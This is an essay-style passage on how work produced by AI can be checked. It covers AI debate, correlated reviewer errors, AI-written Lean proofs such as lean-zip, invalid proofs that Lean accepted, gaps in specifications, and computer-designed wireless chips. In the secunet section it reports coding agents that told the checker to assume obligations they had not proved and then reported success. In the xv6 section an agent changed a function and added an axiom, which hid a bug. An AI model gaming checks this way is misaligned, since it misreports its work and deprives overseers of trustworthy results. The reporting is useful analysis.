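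The judge doesn't have to understand the whole design. The critic might claim that a compiler can corrupt data, then that it mishandles atomic writes, then that it splits one particular write in two. The defender can challenge each claim, and the disagreement narrows until the judge only has to look at two instructions. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of each handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

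Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. The critic must be able to find the flaw and break it down into steps the judge can check. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which the critic can't do this. An argument may have so many steps that the critic can't say which one is wrong, even when it can tell that the conclusion is. The judge then has no reason to prefer the critic.

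Some defects also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a new rubber seal will crack after 12 years in contact with a coolant, and the longest test so far has run for 18 months. They can argue about the chemistry and tests at higher temperatures, but neither has data from a seal that old. Even the best debate can only lead the judge to a sensible estimate based on today's evidence.

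Unlike with the seal, everything needed to demonstrate the FFmpeg bug has been in the code since 2010, so a good enough critic could have pointed it out on the day of the change. Better reviewers, debate and re-audit can help with defects of this kind. For the seal, they can help decide what to test and for how long, but somebody still has to wait for the result.

### Correlated errors

Debate and double-checking are both less useful when the participants' errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same defects. The chance that two checkers both miss a defect is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses a defect the first has missed.

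Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and 1% of defects get past both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both. A manager who tests the reviewers separately would not notice this overlap, because each still misses 10% of defects.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how such overlaps arose in the 27 programs mentioned in the first section. Students at two universities had written the same missile-defence program without discussing it, and each version had passed 200 random tests. At least two programs then failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

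About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student handled the case where the angle at the chosen point is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that the mistakes people share may also be the ones testing is least likely to catch.

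*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs from different models and coding tools. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This correlation made voting less useful than theory predicts, but voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs and groups of three on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

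Different language models also give some of the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. The 60% here measures agreement after both have erred, unlike the 60% in the example above, which measures how often they err together. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. Using the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get independent reviews.

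Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of k judges with correlation ρ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, or 2.2 for this panel. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. Mahmud found that asking the same model repeatedly didn't help either. Three models each gave five opinions per module. The five were identical for at least 93% of modules, and taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy.

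There is some evidence that a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. The experiment was also small, and Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

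A developer can estimate how many bugs two audits both missed by comparing the bugs they found. Category Labs describes the method, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one audit finds 100 bugs and another finds 80, with 20 in common, the first found a quarter of the second's bugs. If it also found a quarter of all bugs, there are 400 in total, and 240 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the audits are independent. Auditors who tend to miss the same bugs will also find more of the same bugs, which makes the estimate too low.

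Checkers that use different methods are less likely to share blind spots. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes a search for bugs in zlib, a compression library that people have reviewed for decades. The security firm's AI agent concluded that further reading was unlikely to find much and built random tests instead. The most successful of them recreated conditions that zlib's existing random tests had not covered and that arise only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as zlib produces it. The opposite change worked for LLVM, where Lebar's random tests had almost stopped finding bugs when the agents began to read the code.

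## A compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct

Random testing of CCC depended on an oracle, which most new programs lack. Formal verification doesn't need an oracle. Someone states in a mathematical language what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it for every permitted input. The proof therefore covers rare inputs that might otherwise take years to expose a flaw.

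Few programs have been proved correct, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI agent did this work for zlib, the compression library. De Moura created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib from C to Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude had no special training in proving theorems. The resulting program is called lean-zip.

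### What Claude proved

Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib's compression method, which passed the library's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about this version. The main theorem is that compressing data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data, whatever the compression level.

A simpler compressor shows how one proof can cover so many inputs. It replaces each run of identical letters with its length and the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a1b". An empty text comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. If a text comes back unchanged, so does the same text with one letter added at the front. The compressor either adds 1 to the first count or starts a new run with a count of 1, and in both cases decompression gives the new letter followed by the old text. Any text can be built from the empty text by adding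 one letter at a time, so this argument, called induction, proves that every text comes back unchanged.

De Moura explains that the one-gigabyte limit is a by-product of how Claude constructed the proof. The program may handle larger files correctly, but the theorem doesn't cover them. A later version of the theorem, in a presentation on Lean's website, lets the program's user choose the limit.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that lean-zip saves any space, since a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. It doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can open files compressed by other programs, either. The evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's tests, which can miss errors in cases they don't cover.

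### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. It has only a few thousand lines of code, so experts can examine it closely. The AI that writes the proof can be far more complicated and may make any number of mistakes, because a correct kernel rejects any invalid step.

Some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take 150 days. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that, at least in theory, the contents of a proof don't matter as long as the statement is right and the proof exists.

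People still have to read the theorem's statement and check the definitions behind it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a valid proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. If "compress" in the theorem meant a different function from the one in the released program, the theorem could be true and still be useless to the program's users.

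### Testing the verified program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a blogger used a Claude agent to try to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early when it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which feed random or damaged inputs to a program and check for crashes. They completed 105.8 million runs on lean-zip's compression, decompression and archive-handling code in about 19 hours.

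They found no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of data, in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

One was a crash in the code that opens ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it. A 156-byte archive can list a file size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, and lean-zip crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the archive's actual size.

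The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. But a 64-bit total starts again from zero when it reaches 2^64. If an archive falsely listed a file's size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than fit. This buffer overflow affected every version of Lean released up to then.

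The clean fuzzing result for the verified code is only modest evidence about the proofs. Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems, and a fuzzer designed to detect crashes may miss wrong output. Even if every run had compressed and restored typical data correctly, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about three in 100 million. The theorem rules out failure for every input under a gigabyte, if its assumptions hold.

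### Code without proofs

The archive code crashed because nobody had proved anything about it. An earlier program, the C compiler CompCert, had the same pattern of defects. Researchers had proved many of its translation steps correct. When Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, they found none of the usual optimiser bugs in those steps, as kirancodes.me recalls, but they did find bugs in the unverified part that first processes the source code.

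A product that its makers call verified may therefore contain a lot of unverified code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified at the German company secunet. A checking program confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. These established that some basic components compute the right function, but for the protocol software and all the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they mostly established only that the program would not fail with errors such as reading outside its memory.

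Agents sometimes add to the unproved part themselves. At secunet, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations told the checker to assume them, then reported success. Agents later excluded whole sections of code from proof. The company couldn't forbid all such exclusions, because code that communicates with the operating system sometimes needs them.

An unproved assumption can also hide a bug that the agent hasn't noticed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. When they asked an agent to prove one function correct, it changed the function and added a new axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The paper reports that this hid a bug the agent had not spotted.

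### A valid proof of the wrong specification

A proof can also be complete and valid while its specification leaves out something important. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no items out of order. Lean would accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though it doesn't sort anything.

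A sample test in Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* has this gap, because it checks only that each item is no larger than the next. A better specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it didn't require each item to appear the same number of times, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.

Real omissions are harder to spot. One of secunet's encryption schemes, FrodoKEM, packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof obligation, as well as the official test examples for the smallest version. Only the examples for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

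In secunet's software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two values in the calculation of the encryption keys. Again, every proof obligation passed. The connection seemed to start normally because the opening exchange didn't use these keys. But OpenSSH, an independently written program running on the other side, couldn't read the first encrypted message. A test between two copies of the agent's program might have missed the fault, since both would have made the same swap.

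Such errors can last for years. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding one in a cryptography library's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. The error had been there since the first version in August 2024. The verification system was set to accept the proof linking the code to this specification without checking it, so nobody saw that the two disagreed. The library's status page nevertheless listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the library's developers.

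### The trusted base

Every proof about a program also has a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. Lean's runtime is part of lean-zip's trusted base. The theorem describes what the code does when the runtime works properly, so the buffer overflow didn't contradict it.

The compiler usually belongs to the trusted base too. Philipp notes that secunet's proofs apply to the source code, while customers would run machine code produced by an unverified version of GCC. A compiler error could therefore break a program even if all its proofs are valid.

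Hardware can also differ from the model used in a proof. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that can let one program obtain another's secret data. Formal proofs did not protect against them because the processors did things that the models left out.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a very short Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. The theorem is true, but the same trick would have made Lean accept any false statement.

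The trick used a function that extracts part of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which proofs refer to, and separate compiled code, which runs faster. Given a request for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original text.

Lean normally does a calculation by working through the definition, but an option called "native_decide" lets a proof run the compiled code and use its answer. The false proof used both methods, and one showed that the extracted text was empty while the other showed that it was not.

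A proof that contains a contradiction can reach any conclusion. For example, a proof might assume both that the text is empty and that it is not. The first assumption implies that either the text is empty or Fermat's Last Theorem holds. The second rules out the text being empty, so Fermat's Last Theorem must hold.

The option adds the compiled code's answer to the proof as an axiom, and the kernel never ran that code. The kernel correctly checked that the theorem followed from the axioms, but one of those axioms was false.

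A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Proofs normally need at most three standard ones. The list for the false proof contained a fourth, with "native_decide" in its name. A reader who saw it would know that the theorem was only as reliable as the compiler.

Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within five days, but it wasn't the first of its kind. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, December 2025) described another, in a function that combines the items of a list. When the function was told to add up the list 1, 2, 3 and to stop at a position past the list's end, its definition gave 6 but its compiled code gave 0.

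Checking the axioms protects the theorem but not the compiled program that users run. If lean-zip calls a function with a similar mismatch, it could produce wrong output even though its proof uses only standard axioms.

### Separate checkers

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because a bug left one part of certain complex definitions unchecked. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this bug made it possible to prove any statement. Less than a week earlier, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

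A second checker reduces this risk if different people wrote it. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz proof, but a week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. These details come from de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

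A false proof must therefore get past every checker in use, which is much harder if their errors are not correlated. Lean now comes with several checkers and a tool that runs them together. The tool also confirms that the AI has proved exactly the statement a trusted person wrote and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends the tool for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

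The website Lean Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs, which is differential testing of the checkers. When someone fixes a checker, users can run old proofs through the new version. This re-audit takes unusually little work because no one has to study the proofs again.

### The falling cost of proofs

Proving a program correct used to be practical only for small and critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. According to ImperialViolet, its developers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

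ImperialViolet then tried AI on part of a program that decompresses Zstandard files. The program builds a table from a list of probabilities, and the models had to prove that every table it could produce has four properties. Several models each did this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the monthly allowance of a $20 subscription. They had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about. The whole program was also ten times slower than the standard one, so cheap proofs don't yet guarantee that a program is practical to use.

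Companies and universities report large savings on bigger projects. For FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about six hours of human supervision with the six weeks that a junior developer needed for similar work. From this single comparison, he estimates that supervision, including other review and preparation, took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand.

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. The work took 27 days instead of an estimated five to six months, according to the presentation on Lean's website. People still had to devise the new proof strategies. Microsoft engineers are verifying SymCrypt, the company's main cryptography library, as they rewrite it. One of them, Son Ho, said they were verifying code faster than they could write it.

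GitHub has tried to automate the whole process, including the choice of what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that its agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human work. They also found real bugs in software that flies drones. The number of theorems is a poor measure of success, though, because many theorems about a program can be true but unimportant.

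### Writing the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what to prove. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 884 tasks in which an AI system gets a Python program and must write a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. The main comparison used part of the benchmark. An AI judge compared each system's theorems with reference theorems, and a score of 1 meant that they were equivalent.

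| System | Files Lean accepted | Own theorems fully proved | Match with reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single attempt | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |

Lean accepts files in which a theorem has only a placeholder for its proof, so the 100% figures don't mean that the agents proved their theorems. Acceptance also doesn't show that a theorem states the right property. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a specification can have no syntax or type errors and still describe the wrong relationship between input and output.

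The highest match for any system, including two not in the table, was 0.156. Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving them. The scores may exaggerate the problem, since a theorem can differ from the reference and still be useful. They also depend on a language model's judgement. Developers have since released stronger coding models. On CLEVER, an older benchmark that gives systems more guidance about what to prove, Claude Code now solves nearly all the tasks.

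Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, found a similar difficulty with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote formal specifications for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 85.0% of the problems unaided and 95.1% when given a correct specification. When it had to write its own specifications, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Like the specification in the sorting example, most of the rest covered only part of the required behaviour.

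Part of the gain from a correct specification may come from information that an engineer with a new problem wouldn't have. Ma and colleagues had access to the known fix and the hidden tests when they prepared the specifications, though they checked that the specifications didn't give away the fix.

One of their examples shows how easy it is to leave a condition out of a specification. A plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The specification requires every point to lie inside a rectangle. Because that alone would allow a rectangle a thousand times too large, it also requires each side to touch at least one point.

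People can test a specification much as they test a program. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the old, faulty code failed each specification, then made small changes to the correct code and checked that most of the altered versions failed too. They also had AI auditors try to write incorrect programs that would meet the specifications. De Moura suggests another method, using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that a faster one always gives the same result.

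Trying to prove a doubtful specification can also expose its mistakes. The xv6 researchers did this deliberately, and at Category Labs verification revealed bugs that Opus 4.8 had missed. But none of these methods can guarantee that a specification matches what people want, because their wishes exist only in ordinary language or in their heads.

### Properties that resist specification

Some properties need a more detailed model of the program than most proofs use. For example, a password checker that stops at the first wrong letter always gives the right answer, but takes slightly longer when more letters at the start are correct. An attacker who measures the time can guess the password one letter at a time. A proof about the checker's answers would not reveal this. De Moura expects proofs to cover timing if the specification includes it, while secunet relied on tests and left such proofs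 for later work.

Whoever writes a specification for a larger system has to decide how much detail to include. *Specula* (2026), which uses AI agents to write specifications of existing software, found that agents can't reliably decide this without expert guidance. They also struggle to identify conditions that must always hold, because real code rarely states them. For a well-known protocol, agents often use the textbook conditions even when the programmers deliberately departed from them.

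Other requirements depend on human judgement. Philipp could prove that secunet's graphical interface would not fail with certain errors, but not that it was smooth or pleasant to look at. People may also disagree about what a program should do. Engineers can prove that a voting system follows its counting rule, but somebody else has to decide whether the rule is fair.

Still other requirements concern the world outside the program. Engineers could prove that a river-forecasting program solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the river. If the equations leave out the effect of a new dam, the forecasts could be wrong for years while every proof about the program remains valid.

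## Wireless chips whose layout engineers cannot interpret

Someone who doubts lean-zip's proofs can still read the program and follow how it compresses a file. With some computer-designed wireless chips, engineers can state what the chip should do, simulate it and measure it, but they can't explain why its layout works.

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. They contain transistors and metal shapes that filter, split or combine the signals. At 60 gigahertz (60 billion cycles a second), a wave in the chip's insulating layers is only about 2.5 millimetres long, so a small change to a metal shape can alter how the signal passes through it. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, calls these chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in the university's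 *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

### Designing backwards from the signal

Sengupta's group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used an approach called inverse design. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the electrical behaviour they wanted and searched for a metal pattern that would produce it.

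Engineers describe that behaviour with scattering parameters. For each pair of connection points, or ports, these give the strength and timing of the wave that leaves one port when a wave enters the other. A specification for a signal splitter might require that, from 30 to 40 gigahertz, at least 45% of the power entering port 1 leaves through each of ports 2 and 3, and at most 5% bounces back.

The search treats the metal layer as a grid of pixels, each either metal or empty. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes grids ranging from 10 by 10 pixels for structures 200 micrometres wide to 25 by 25 pixels for structures 500 micrometres wide. A 15-by-15 grid allows 2^225 patterns, or about 5 × 10^67, so nobody could simulate them all.

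Karahan and colleagues simulated a set of patterns and used the results to train neural networks that predict a pattern's behaviour from its image. A search program started with 4,000 random patterns. A network predicted how each would behave, and the program kept those closest to the specification and changed them at random to produce the next 4,000. The program repeated this until a pattern appeared to meet the specification. Designing a structure 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

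Most of the time saved comes from predicting how a design will behave instead of running a full simulation, which solves the equations of electromagnetism throughout the structure. In *Alpha-RF* (2026), which applies a similar idea to radio filters, a neural network cut the average time to evaluate a design from four minutes to less than a tenth of a second. At those speeds, one round of 4,000 candidates would take 11 days by simulation and under seven minutes by prediction.

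### Searches that select the network's mistakes

A search tends to pick patterns whose performance the network overestimates. Suppose that 4,000 candidates all lose the same amount of signal, and that the network's estimates of the loss have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 decibels. The candidate with the lowest predicted loss will, on average, lose about 1.1 decibels more than predicted. A network that is accurate on typical patterns can therefore still be wrong about the one the search selects.

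Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026), in *K-TRAIL*, warn that such errors can lead a search to structures that fail in full simulation. In one example, adding a single metal pixel substantially changed how much signal passed through. Neural networks tend to interpolate smoothly between their training patterns, so they can miss sharp changes like this. Saha and colleagues feed full simulation results back into the design process and simulate the final candidates again before choosing one.

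Zolkov, Chenna and Hashemi (2026), in *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization*, go further and simulate every candidate. Their neural network learns only how to represent layouts and never predicts performance, so the search can't favor a layout because of a prediction error. They had three couplers manufactured, each of which splits a signal into two copies a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) apart. Across bands from 10 to 60 gigahertz, the measured losses were below 1.5 decibels and the separation was within two degrees of the intended 90.

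Full simulation removes the network's errors, but its results still depend on data about the materials and on which frequencies and surroundings the designer chooses to simulate. Measuring a manufactured chip tests these assumptions too.

### What the group made and measured

Karahan and colleagues had some of their designs manufactured, and the chips performed much as the networks had predicted. According to MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?*, a foundry made the chips with a standard 90-nanometre process. The chips included a broadband amplifier containing asymmetrical three-port structures found by the search, as James (2025) reports in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*.

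*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports an earlier amplifier with an output of about 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide band, and an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. The metal network at its output looks almost arbitrary.

The group has since automated more of the work. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to select the circuit's arrangement, then inverse design to generate the metal structures, producing a layout ready for manufacture. The paper includes measurements of finished chips.

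All these measurements come from prototypes. They are good evidence that the designs work when new, but they don't show how thousands of copies would perform after ten years in cars.

### What humans cannot understand

Sengupta said of the structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Engineers can see every piece of metal, and the physics is well known, but they cannot explain the structure by what each part does. In a conventional layout, an engineer can identify a spiral that stores magnetic energy and two facing plates that store electric energy, and can predict the effect of widening the gap between the plates. In a pattern that resembles a QR code, the behaviour comes from all the metal together, and no piece has a separate function.

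Even a search with simple steps and no machine learning can produce layouts that engineers cannot interpret. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes one such search at the University of Southern California. Vinay Chenna's program starts with a readable shape such as a spiral, changes one pixel at a time, runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if the circuit improves. Tower Semiconductor manufactured the resulting chips. Neither Chenna nor his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can explain why the shapes work.

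Engineers' inability to explain a layout matters most when the chip doesn't work as intended. If a conventional filter passes the wrong frequency, its designer has a short list of likely causes, but the designer of a filter no one can interpret may have to run the design search again. Sengupta said that the tools have pitfalls that human designers still need to correct. An engineer is less likely to spot one in a pattern that looks random even when it works.

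Princeton's newer software lets engineers give up some performance for a more readable layout. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes one mode that searches for the best performance and another that produces more traditional layouts, which are easier to analyse, debug and validate. isscc-kb's *Princeton University*, an index of papers from a leading chip conference, lists a 2026 paper on amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". A buyer could therefore insist on a readable layout and find out how much performance is lost.

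### Checks before manufacture

Before sending any design to a factory, engineers put it through a series of checks known as sign-off. A chip starts as a description of its function in a programming language for hardware. Software converts this description into a network of logic gates, each of which combines a few ones and zeros, and then into metal and silicon shapes. Most of the checks look for errors introduced by these conversions.

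| Check | What software compares | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Functional simulation | The design's outputs with the expected ones | The chosen inputs cover the ways it could fail |
| Equivalence checking | Two descriptions of the logic, for all inputs | The first description is correct |
| Layout against circuit | The circuit found in the drawn shapes with the intended one | The software recognises every component |
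| Layout rules | Widths and gaps with the factory's limits | The limits are safe for unusual patterns |
| Timing analysis | Signal delays with the clock period | The delay models cover heat, low voltage and variation between chips |
| Electromagnetic simulation | Predicted signals with the specification | The simulated conditions match those in use |
| Ageing models | Predicted wear with the planned lifetime | Wear follows the pattern seen in earlier tests |

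Equivalence checking, which tests whether two versions of a circuit always give the same output, depends least on human judgement. It works whether or not an engineer finds the second version readable. One version might calculate "A and (B or C)" and another "(A and B) or (A and C)". Three inputs give only eight cases, and the two versions agree in all of them. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, so the checker uses mathematical reasoning instead of trying each one, much as formal verification of software does.

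Layout rules and timing analysis also work the same way whoever made the design. A rule may require a certain gap between neighbouring wires, and software measures every gap. At 3 gigahertz, a signal has about 333 trillionths of a second to get from one storage element to the next, and software adds up the delays along each path. Zolkov and colleagues built basic geometric checks into their layout generator, which rejects any layout where a conductor is broken or two separate conductors come too close.

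The rules and models used to check a layout are themselves based on familiar designs. A factory writes its layout rules after seeing which shapes it can make reliably, and most of those shapes came from conventional chips. An irregular pattern may meet every rule and still be unusually sensitive to small variations in manufacturing. Engineers can test for this by simulating many slightly altered copies, but they have to choose how large the alterations should be.

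Equivalence checking is little help for an inverse-designed radio structure, because its function depends on the exact shape of the metal rather than on a set of logic gates. Engineers must rely mostly on electromagnetic simulation, which covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A filter might meet its specification from 30 to 40 gigahertz but pass unwanted signals at 75 gigahertz, which nobody simulated. With a conventional filter, an engineer might know from experience to check that frequency.

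Ageing models involve the longest extrapolation. Engineers run test chips hot so that years of wear happen in weeks, then calculate how long the same wear would take at normal temperatures. For many kinds of wear, they estimate the speed-up as e^((E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E measures how strongly heat speeds up the process. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C represent almost nine years at 55°C, but if E is really 0.5, they represent only about two and a half years.

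Metal also wears out when strong currents gradually push its atoms along, a process called electromigration. An engineer knows roughly where the current will concentrate in a spiral and can widen the metal there. Finding those places in a random-looking pattern requires calculating the current in every pixel, which software can do, but only if someone requests it.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

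Function and layout are more separate in digital chips than in wireless ones. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to position large components, such as blocks of memory, in the company's AI processors. Each finished placement receives a score based on estimated wire length, crowding and density. Other software then positions the small logic gates and draws the wires.

Engineers specify what the processor computes before AlphaChip places its components, so equivalence checking and timing analysis can compare the finished design with that specification, even if the placement looks strange. A poor placement will usually make the chip slower, larger or less power-efficient, and the normal checks measure all three before manufacture. The ageing models still matter because the placement affects where heat and current concentrate.

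The public dispute is about whether AlphaChip beats other methods. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and found that an older search technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Google replied that the group had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* re-examined the paper and in 2024 added an addendum rather than retracting it.

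Outsiders can't fully settle the argument because Google's own chip designs are private. If the critics are right, Google used a weaker tool than it could have, but its processors still had to pass the same functional checks.

Other companies use AI in a similar role. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that customers of the chip-design software company Synopsys have sent factories more than 100 production designs optimised with its AI tool.

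### How often the first chip works

Sign-off often misses problems. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version could be sold without a redesign. The figure in 2024 was 14.4%, already the lowest in two decades according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

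The first chips from the factory therefore serve as another acceptance check. Most of the faults behind the 5% figure were found before customers bought any chips, so they are not latent defects. But the figure suggests that engineers can't rely on checks before manufacture to find every important fault, even in designs they understand.

The survey doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants had moved beyond pilot projects in using AI to check their designs, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. Chips also now contain more processors and depend on more software. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that checking takes about half of project time and that most projects are late, which may leave less time for the hardest faults.

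### Processors that failed late

Hardware flaws can stay hidden for years even in chips designed by experienced engineers. Operators of large data centres have found processors that occasionally compute a wrong answer without crashing or raising an alarm, a problem called silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper by engineers at Facebook, describes a processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. A program that unpacked files used the calculation to work out their sizes, so it treated some files as empty and they disappeared.

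*Cores that Don't Count* (2021), by Google engineers, reports a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines. One core made an encryption mistake that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data. Any test on that core alone would have passed, but decrypting the data on other machines produced gibberish. Alibaba later found about 3.6 faulty processors per 10,000 among more than a million.

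Most of these seem to be manufacturing flaws in individual chips, so a perfect layout would not have prevented them. They still show how long a wrong answer can go unnoticed when there is no second result to compare it with. Companies detect them by running calculations with known answers on processors already in service, which is a form of re-audit.

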